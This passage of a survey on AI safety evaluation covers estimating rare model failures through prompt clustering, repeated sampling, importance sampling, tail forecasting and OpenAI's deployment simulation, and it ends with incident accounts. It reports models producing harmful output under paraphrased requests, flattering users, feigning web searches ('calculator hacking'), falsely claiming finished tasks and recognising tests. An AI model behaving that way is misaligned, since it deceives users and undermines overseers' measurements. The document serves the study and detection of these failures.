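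Both studies clustered only tasks that some model had failed, so neither can show whether failing prompts are rarer than passing ones. Prompts that form a coherent group can also be rare in use, like the company's 300 failing prompts.

### What a codebook of prompt meanings can miss

Suppose one cell contains questions about drug doses. The model misplaces a decimal point on 1% of them, follows outdated advice on another 1%, and overlooks an allergy on another 1%. A typical prompt from this cell has a 3% chance of exposing one of these errors. Even if the medoid exposes one, a tester who fixes that error and sees the medoid pass may wrongly conclude that the whole cell is safe.

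The same error can also appear in several cells, as when a model misplaces decimal points in questions about doses, taxes and recipes. Each cell then gives the suite another chance to catch it. Dividing prompts by meaning therefore works better for errors that spread across many subjects than for several unrelated errors within one subject.

ProbeLLM's representation could separate the three dosing errors, but it needs a description of each error, which can be written only after a model has made that error. The method can sort known failures and suggest where to test next, but it can't place an untested prompt according to an error nobody has seen. Saban's method has the same limitation because it needs results from earlier models.

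### Measurements of distance and density

*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) reports a result that seems to contradict the idea that failures lie in sparse regions. For several Llama models, the researchers sorted MMLU and ARC-Challenge questions by whether the model had answered correctly, formed sets with different shares of correct answers, and measured the average distance between question representations within each set. This distance rose steadily with accuracy, so the questions the models failed were closer together. The researchers suggest looking for failures among the least dispersed questions, whereas a tester who expects failures in sparse regions would look at the most isolated ones.

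However, average distance within a set differs from local density. A tight group of failures can still lie far from every other question, and a codebook may give it no prototype if it is small. The finding also concerns academic questions on which errors are common, so it may not apply to rare failures.

Software testers have a related method called adaptive random testing, which picks each new test to be far from earlier ones. Yoon and Feldt (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, adapted it to prompt templates, using several measures of string distance and taking earlier test results into account. They found failures with fewer tests. This suggests that distance between prompts is related to failure, but it doesn't show that failures are more common in sparse regions. Spreading tests out can help whether failures fill a dense region or a sparse one, because a test near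 one that passed will probably pass too.

Kjorvezir and colleagues found that, for academic questions, a question's closeness to a kept prompt added almost no information beyond its category and difficulty. If this also holds for rare failures, medoids should miss them about as often as random prompts do.

A direct test would measure each prompt's distance to the nearest medoid, run the model on a random sample of prompts and check whether failures become more frequent with distance. This test needs a very large sample when failures are rare. If the true failure rate were 0.1% among the most distant tenth of prompts and 0.05% among the rest, a tester would need about 47,000 prompts from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

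### What observational studies cannot show

Even a strong correlation between distance and failure would not prove that rarity causes failure. Rare prompts may be longer, harder or more ambiguous than common ones, and automated judges may make more mistakes on them. Comparing prompts of similar length and difficulty would help, but a tester can match only on properties that someone has measured. The correlation could also change with the embedding model, since density depends on how that model arranges prompts.

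Training density is particularly hard to study because outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most leading models. Sharma and Chopra used the number of public repositories as a substitute, and they acknowledge that their results cannot establish a cause. They suggest training models on small invented languages of equal complexity and varying how much of each language a model sees. Differences in performance would then show the effect of exposure rather than the difficulty of the language.

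If distance reliably predicts failure, testing more distant prompts will find more failures, even if the tester doesn't know the cause. But a correlation measured on one system may not hold for the next. For example, GPT-5.4's failures in Whitespace disappeared once it could run code, although the prompts were just as rare as before.

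## Repeated sampling and rare outputs on ordinary prompts

A tester who samples only one response to each prompt will usually miss a rare output, even if the prompts are well chosen. Such outputs matter because deployed models answer so many prompts. Angell and colleagues point out that if each query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, a model answering a million queries a day will give about one harmful response daily. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect that events too unlikely to show up in testing will occur regularly once the public uses a model.

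### Ten thousand responses to each request

Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from the safety benchmark StrongREJECT, none of which contained jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each of five open models, they compared one greedy response with 10,000 randomly sampled responses. A model produces a greedy response by always picking the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). A small language model trained as a judge scored every response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

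| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Running these 313 requests once with greedy decoding would flag five of them for Llama-3.1-8B. Repeating the run would flag no others, because greedy decoding would give the same responses.

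Judge errors could explain some of the increase. If the judge wrongly marked one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag about 63% of requests even for a model that never failed. If the false-alarm rate were the same for every model and request, Olmo's result would limit it to about one in 50,000, and false alarms alone would flag at most 17.9% of requests for any model. But the rate may differ between models, for example if one often gives partial refusals that the judge misclassifies.

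More sampling also changed the ranking of the models. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did. After 1,000 samples per request, it gave them to more. This can happen because the share of requests with at least one harmful response in k samples is the average of

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

over all requests, where p is a request's elicitation probability. Suppose model A always fails on 2% of requests and never on the others, while model B fails once in 1,000 responses to every request. With one sample per request, A fails on 2% of requests and B on 0.1%. With 1,000 samples, A still fails on 2% but B fails at least once on 63%. Yet B gives only a twentieth as many harmful responses overall, so the share after many samples is a poor guide to how often users will receive them.

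### Importance sampling

Measuring small probabilities by ordinary sampling is expensive. If the elicitation probability is one in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 responses will include no failures. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They sample from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful responses more often, then correct for the modification. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives response x, and q(x) the probability that the copy does. If h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k responses is

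(1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

This is similar to inverse-probability weighting, but it weights responses instead of prompts. Suppose a tenth of the copy's responses are harmful, and the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give each of them. About 50 of 500 sampled responses will be harmful, and each of those counts as 0.001 of a failure. The estimate of the original's failure rate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000.

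In practice the ratio p/q varies, and a few responses with large weights can dominate the estimate. In the experiments, 500 to 1,000 responses from the copy gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary responses. The method also worked for two milder problems, flattery and invented facts, each tested on 20 harmless but leading questions. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for rarer failures. Angell and colleagues chose leading questions because the chance of either problem on a typical safe prompt was too small to check by ordinary sampling. Their results therefore cover plainly worded requests and questions, but not a representative sample of everyday use.

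The estimate is unbiased only if the copy can produce every harmful response that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by blending the copy with the original or by switching to the original partway through a response. Building the copy requires the model's weights, so outside testers cannot use the method on most commercial models.

The smallest estimates are also hard to check. Angell and colleagues excluded a request from their accuracy comparison if none of its 10,000 ordinary responses was harmful. The comparison therefore supports estimates around one in 1,000 much better than estimates around one in a billion.

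### Low-probability estimation over prompts

Research on estimating such small probabilities in language models began with rare prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, named the problem low-probability estimation. They drew random strings of tokens from eight specified distributions and asked how often a small model would output a particular token. The model always gave the same output to the same input, so the rare outputs in the title came from rare prompts.

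The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion samples, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token, was the most accurate. Fitting a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolating it was less accurate but still better than ordinary sampling.

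They are still interested in extrapolation because searching for inputs can fail even when the probability is easy to estimate. For example, it is infeasible to find an input that gives one particular output of a cryptographic hash function, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of how often that output occurs. A later comparison, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), reports that for the rarest targets the search often finds no triggering input, so the estimate falls to zero.

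In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare responses in stages, using only the model's responses. They tested the method on extremely long or repetitive responses, which waste computing power. In a simplified version, a tester starts with 100 random prompts, keeps the ten with the longest responses, and generates variants whose responses are at least as long. If three rounds each keep a tenth of the prompts, and 20 of the final 100 responses pass the target length, the estimated probability of such a response is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.0002.

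The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it draws its prompts from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as failure rates in real use. They also note that OpenAI's replay of production traffic, which uses realistic prompts, loses precision when failures are rare enough.

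### Paraphrases and medoids

A medoid can represent its cell well only if similar prompts have similar elicitation probabilities. To test how much wording matters, Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests. They then estimated the probability of a harmful response to every version.

The probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the table compares the original wording with the most harmful paraphrase for each model.

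| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

Ordinary sampling confirmed that the worst paraphrases were more likely than the original wordings to produce harmful responses. With 100 responses to each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst paraphrases. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

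This comparison doesn't show that paraphrasing makes requests more harmful on average. Even if all 26 wordings of a request were interchangeable, the most harmful one would be a paraphrase 96% of the time. Some paraphrases also changed the request slightly, for example from how to beat up a neighbour to how to confront him physically. Still, wordings that most readers would consider equivalent can have very different elicitation probabilities.

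An embedding model would probably put all 26 wordings of the xenophobia request in one cell. Suppose the wordings occur equally often and the medoid is the original wording. For Llama-3.1-8B, running the medoid 100 times would have about a one in 77,000 chance of revealing the failure. The average elicitation probability in the cell is at least 1.1%, because the worst paraphrase alone contributes that much, so drawing a wording at random for each of the 100 runs would have at least a 66% chance of revealing it.

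The advantage of varying the wording is general. Suppose a tester has n runs and can either run one random prompt from a cell n times or draw a new random prompt for each run. If p is a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance of missing every failure is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ with one prompt and (1 − average p)ⁿ with new ones. By Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions, the chance with one prompt is at least as high. For n greater than 1, the two are equal only if every prompt in the cell has the same p. Repeating one prompt is useful mainly when the tester needs to know that prompt's own probability.

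### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probabilities of a few hundred prompts and use them to predict the highest probability among many thousands of prompts. The prediction can warn of a failure that has not yet appeared in testing.

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

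where log is the natural logarithm. A higher probability gives a higher score. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and one in two has 0.37. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with scores above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions log S falls roughly in a straight line at high scores:

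log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The i-th highest of m scores counts as the level that a share of about i/m of all prompts exceeds. To forecast the highest score among n prompts, they look for the score Q that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S equal to 1/n gives

log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

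Q corresponds to a probability of exp(−exp(−Q)). Suppose the line implies that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one prompt in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above one in 10,000. Then a is about −5.68 and b is about −19.5. Each tenfold increase in n divides −log p by 1.5, so the forecasts rise quickly.

| Number of prompts | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
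|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The published formula, Q = −(log n − b)/a, has a sign error and does not follow from the line before it. In this example, it would forecast a highest probability of 99% among 1,000 prompts instead of 0.01%. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) restates the formula with the correct sign. The original forecasts were accurate, which suggests that only the printed version is wrong.

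### Accuracy of the forecasts

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts, and checked their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability on 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is the same as assuming that −log p is log-normally distributed. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

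| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, so a single forecast gives only a rough idea of the highest probability. Larger evaluation sets reduced the error. In forecasts for 10,000 prompts, it fell from 2.2 with 100 evaluation prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

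The direction of the error also matters, because an underestimate could make a developer too confident. The straight line underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. On multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, the straight line underestimated it about 24% of the time, while the baseline did so in over 90% of the published comparisons.

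Most of the forecasts about dangerous topics used the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using keyword counts from repeated sampling, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. When the highest probability was below 50% in evaluation but above 50% in deployment, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three quarters of the time.

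The chance of at least one harmful response can be high even when every prompt has a low elicitation probability. For example, if each of 500,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful response, the chance of at least one is over 99%. A forecast of this overall chance therefore has to include the many low-probability prompts as well as the worst ones.

All the Claude models in these tests date from 2024, and current models may have differently shaped tails. The largest test deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation sets, so a forecast for billions of prompts would extrapolate much further than anyone has checked.

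Angell and colleagues tried a related forecast on open models, using their importance-sampling estimates for 7,725 paraphrases. They used 30% of the paraphrases to predict how likely the remaining 70% were to include one with an elicitation probability above a given threshold, and the predictions were close. However, they describe splitting the paraphrases at random, and with 25 paraphrases per request, nearly every request would appear in both parts. The test therefore shows that the forecast works for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting for new kinds of request.

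### When evaluation prompts differ from deployment prompts

The forecast assumes that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. If they don't, one deployment prompt in ten may exceed a score that only one evaluation prompt in 100 exceeds. The line would then assign the wrong frequency to every score, and extending it could make the error larger.

Drawing evaluation prompts from the same distribution may not be enough. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the evaluation set must also contain the kinds of prompt with the highest scores. In one of their experiments, the most dangerous kind makes up 0.32% of all prompts, so a random set of 44 has about an 87% chance of containing none. A line fitted to a set without them describes only the milder prompts, so the forecast can be far too low even though the tester chose the prompts correctly.

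They also tested the forecast on real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic, and counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. With 44 evaluation prompts, the typical forecast for each of 11 open models was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. This ratio showed no clear trend as models grew larger.

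In another test, however, with 5,000 evaluation prompts, forecasts for four of five scores were too high on average. Several of these scores appeared to have an upper limit, and a straight line continues past it. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that fitting ten points in this way tends to give high forecasts even when the tail is exactly straight. When the deployment is 100 times as large as the evaluation set, the average forecast matches what would be expected from a deployment 4.6 times that size. This bias may help explain why Jones and colleagues found underestimates only 34% of the time.

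### Forecasting from medoids

Using medoids as the evaluation set breaks the assumption that evaluation and deployment prompts have the same distribution. If unusual wordings near the edges of cells have the highest elicitation probabilities, clustering discards the extremes that the forecast depends on.

The effect can be large. In the earlier example, the highest elicitation probability among a million prompts is 6.5%, or about one in 15. A tester might use 1,000 medoids from cells of equal size that all have the same distribution of scores. If the medoids never come from the highest-scoring 1% of prompts in their cells but are otherwise typical, the line through their ten highest scores is about 3.6 times as steep as the true one, and the forecast for a million prompts falls to about one in 19,000. Cell weights cannot correct this because they are all equal.

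Medoids can also make the forecast too high. An optimal codebook has more prototypes per input in sparse regions than a random sample has. If prompts in those regions have high elicitation probabilities, they will be overrepresented among the ten highest scores, and the line will overstate how common they are. To correct this error, one can replace i/m with the total cell weight of the medoids that score at least as high as the i-th.

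If a prompt's score is unrelated to its position in the cell, the cell's medoid is as good as a random draw from the cell, and a weighted forecast should be about as accurate as one from random prompts. This is plausible given the earlier evidence that closeness predicts little about success on academic questions, but nobody has tested it for the highest elicitation probabilities.

A small quantization error doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. When each prototype has the weight of its cell, the average distance from prompts to their prototypes equals the Wasserstein distance between the full set of prompts and the codebook. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to produce the other.

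Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of scores can be extremely close in Wasserstein distance and still have very different tails. In a version of their example with a million prompts, raising the scores of about two prompts per million by roughly 24 units changes the Wasserstein distance by less than 0.0001, but the score that only one prompt in a million exceeds rises by at least 10. A codebook can therefore represent nearly all prompts accurately while leaving out the few that determine the worst case.

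None of these forecasting studies used medoids. In the closest experiment, the evaluation prompts came only from the mildest of several families of jailbreak attempts and the deployment prompts came from the other families, and the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Medoids would usually be less one-sided, but a tester who keeps a medoid suite for average scores should still draw a separate random sample for forecasting.

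## Evidence from deployed models

A developer with many users can draw a random sample of prompts large enough to contain many rare ones. OpenAI did this for models in its GPT-5 series and later compared its forecasts with the models' behaviour in real use. The published tests indicate how rare a failure can be and still appear in a very large random sample, and how inaccurate a forecast can be when the prompts are realistic. They provide no direct evidence about clustering because they did not include medoids.

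### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast a new model's behaviour in five steps:

1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
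3. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grading model check every response for each known kind. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and use through OpenAI's API. Even a larger sample would have missed any kind of prompt that occurs only in these excluded categories.

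For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm. Most of the other nine concerned deception, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing so.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 responses, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

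The new model writes only one response to each conversation, so the forecast is the average probability that a conversation elicits a failure. It can't distinguish failures on rare prompts from rare failures on ordinary prompts, although regenerating each flagged response many times would help.

### Representative prompts against hard prompts

OpenAI also tests its models on a set of hard prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. This set covers nine of the harmful-content categories, so three successive releases give 27 changes in rate to predict. In 13 of them, the rate in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 changes (92%), and the hard prompts predicted seven (54%). Over all 27 changes, deployment simulation predicted the direction of 20 and the hard prompts predicted 16.

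Thirteen changes is a small sample, and the two methods gave different results on only five of them. Simulation was right on all five, but three were changes in extremism, which covers praise, propaganda, recruitment and assistance for extremist causes. Of the ten changes outside extremism, simulation was right on nine and the hard prompts on seven.

The extremism results are striking because the hard prompts never produced a failure.

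| Model | Failure rate on hard extremism prompts | Extremist responses per 100,000 in real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The lowest rates must come from very few responses, so the exact size of the early changes is uncertain. At GPT-5.4's rate, though, a sample of 700,000 would contain about 32 extremist responses.

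OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its hard prompts do not represent average traffic. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the hard prompts for harassment, about 330 times its failure rate in real use. For extremism, its failure rate was lower on the hard prompts than in real use. One possible explanation is that a set built from past failures can miss the prompts on which a new model fails. Another is that the failures are rare outputs. The published rates don't show which explanation is right.

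When every model passes a category, the results also can't show which model is worse. Ties cause the same problem when benchmarks are clustered by source-model scores. Williams and colleagues fitted the relationship between hard-prompt results and earlier models' rates in real use, then used it to make forecasts. For extremism in GPT-5.4, this method predicted 0.1 per 100,000. Simulation predicted 1.3, which correctly indicated an increase but was still 3.5 times too low.

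### The previous model's rates

The simplest forecast is that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would be more accurate than this forecast, but their results did not support it. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

Simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A forecast of no change is already close to correct when the rate changes little, and the simulation also had its own biases.

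The scoring rule also gives common failures more influence. For a forecast rate p and K failures among N responses, the score is

−[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. The two forecasts' scores differed about 73 times as much for fabricated facts, which occurred 322 times per 100,000 responses, as for extremism. So the overall test says little about forecasts of rare failures, much as an average quantization error says little about rare prompts. On extremism alone, simulation's 1.3 was closer to the true rate than the previous model's 0.9 (a smoothed version of the 0.8 in the table).

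Simulation also scored better than the hard-prompt forecasts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). However, the researchers had corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmatory.

The team updated the simulation and fixed its final forecasts in April 2026, after GPT-5.4's release but before any of them looked at the outcomes. An earlier estimate in the system card, published before release, implies 46.6 harassing responses per 100,000. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because other safeguards would block some of these responses, but the rate measured later was 63.4 per 100,000. The two figures may not be fully comparable, but the difference shows that even an estimate from a direct sample of recent traffic can be too low.

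### Calculator hacking and the test environment

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation-based forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better forecast.

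To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran the simulation again with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. This splits the error into two factors:

forecast / actual rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / actual rate)

Apart from the actual rate, both rates on the right-hand side come from simulation with GPT-5.4. The first factor therefore measures the effect of using the previous model's conversations, and the second measures the effect of differences between the test environment and the live product. If the test environment had matched the live product perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator hacking error.

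The researchers suspect that most of the environment error arose because they generated responses with software that differed from the system that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this problem, which a better choice of prompts could not have corrected.

Changes in traffic caused smaller errors that still mattered. In the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI also changed system prompts (standing instructions to the model) during these periods, so shifts in what users asked may explain only part of the variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations may give better forecasts than a sample from a longer period. This fits the prediction that a fixed suite becomes less accurate as traffic changes.

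Matching the environment is harder for agents, because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change outside systems. Letting an untested model act on live systems would also be dangerous. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another language model simulated the tools. It could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A judge model compared a real and a simulated continuation of each session and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

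Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from evaluations, it classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests as evaluations. Medoids from real conversations should also be hard to recognise as tests if the tester keeps the earlier messages, but a medoid from a pool of exam questions would still look like a test, however well it represented the pool.

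### How rare a failure the sample could reveal

An audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues had calculated in advance how common a new kind would have to be for this result to rule it out. They assumed that the audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample and that there were at most ten new kinds. They allowed a 5% chance of missing any kind above the limit. Dividing this equally among ten kinds leaves 0.5% for each, so the limit θ is the rate at which

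P(fewer than 10 occurrences among N responses) = 0.05/10 = 0.005

The number of occurrences follows a binomial distribution. When the rate is this low, a Poisson distribution with mean μ = Nθ is an excellent approximation, and the condition becomes

e^(−μ) · (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μ⁹/9!) = 0.005

The table tries three values of μ for the sample of about 700,000.

| Expected occurrences μ | Corresponding rate | Chance of fewer than ten occurrences |
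|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 70,000 | 45.8% |
| 15 | 1 in 46,667 | 7.0% |
| 20 | 1 in 35,000 | 0.5% |

The solution is μ ≈ 20, so θ = 20/700,000, or 0.00286%. The 3/n rule, which assumes a single kind of failure that one occurrence would reveal, gives 0.00043%. Most of the difference comes from requiring ten occurrences, which raises μ from 3 to 15.7. Allowing for ten kinds of failure raises it to 20.

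The failure rate in the earlier example, 300 prompts in a million, is about ten times this limit, and a sample of 700,000 would contain about 210 failing prompts. But a new kind of failure as rare as extremism was in GPT-5.2 would fall below the limit, and the audit could easily miss it.

The weakest assumption is that the audit always detects a pattern after ten occurrences. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity comes from calculator hacking, the only important new misbehaviour that the researchers know of in these deployments. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and they found that an audit of simulated responses would have revealed it before release. But calculator hacking is fairly common, occurring at about 12 times the detection limit even in GPT-5.4, so finding it is little evidence that the audit would detect a pattern with only 10 or 20 examples.

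Much rarer failures are impractical to measure this way. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have a 9.5% chance of containing at least one case. The registered limit requires an expected 20 cases, which would take 200 million conversations. The researchers suggest that stratified sampling could reduce this number, but no sample of old conversations will reveal a failure that depends on a new ability or tool those conversations did not use. OpenAI therefore still uses adversarial tests for rare, severe risks, and puts the practical limit of its simulations at about one in 200,000 messages.

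### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers rarely have access to a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether public data could replace the logs. They repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024 from volunteers who used older models for free. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent conversations. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

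*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives more detail on a slightly larger set of models. About 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though they predate the behaviour by more than a year. Old prompts can therefore reveal a new failure if they include the kinds of request that trigger it.

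Forecasts were much worse for six categories involving agents and tools, including false claims about tool results. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. However, they also report a mean error of only 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two figures can't be the same kind of average, and a few extreme ratios probably explain the larger one.

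Sheahan and Carroll attribute the difference to changes in how people use AI. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. This fits the theory of mismatched codebooks, in which reweighting old prompts can't make up for missing kinds of prompt. But the categories that depend on tools are also the most sensitive to differences in the test environment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts.

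WildChat can also be used to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll sampled responses from 15 models to 10,000 of its prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge them. For the 11 models with published results from both methods, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging conversations that test for severe misbehaviour (rank correlation 0.97). Behaviour in ordinary chats may therefore also predict severe failures. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more cautious explanation, that common, minor problems largely determine the overall Petri scores. In that case, the two methods could agree almost perfectly about average behaviour even if neither measures rare failures well.

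### Failures that pre-release tests missed

Companies have published detailed accounts of several failures that users or employees noticed before formal tests detected them. Tests can miss a failure because only a rare prompt triggers it, because the model rarely produces that output, because nobody measured the behaviour, or because something went wrong in the system around the model.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of real users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured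 sycophancy. The trial had already used real prompts, so a more representative set of prompts would not have solved the problem without a way to score sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%. OpenAI later traced the increase to rewards for metaphors about creatures in the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as it did in ChatGPT's other responses.

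The habit was concentrated in a small part of the traffic, as a failure on rare prompts would be. But users choose the personality separately from their question, so clustering the questions alone would probably scatter conversations with this personality across many cells. If each medoid had an independent 2.5% chance of being one of these conversations, a suite of 100 would have a 92% chance of including at least one. Even then, someone would have had to count mentions of goblins to detect the habit.

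Other failures came from the systems that run the model. In August and early September 2025, three bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Anthropic's Claude models. The Decoder describes requests sent to the wrong servers, responses with strange characters or broken code, and a fault that made the system choose worse responses too often. The developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

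An intermittent bug of this kind can look to users like a rare output, because the same prompt sometimes works and sometimes fails. But repeated sampling would reveal the bug only if the tests ran on the faulty servers and software.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three further problems, which affected its coding agent in March and April 2026. The first was a lower default setting for how long the model reasons. Internal tests had detected slightly worse results, but Anthropic misjudged the trade-off and accepted them in return for faster responses.

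The second problem was a bug in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The system should have deleted the model's old reasoning once, when the user returned, but it did so again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug went unnoticed in code reviews, automated tests and use by employees, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. A rare condition triggered this system fault, but the condition was the timing of the session rather than the wording of a prompt, so a codebook of prompt texts could not represent it.

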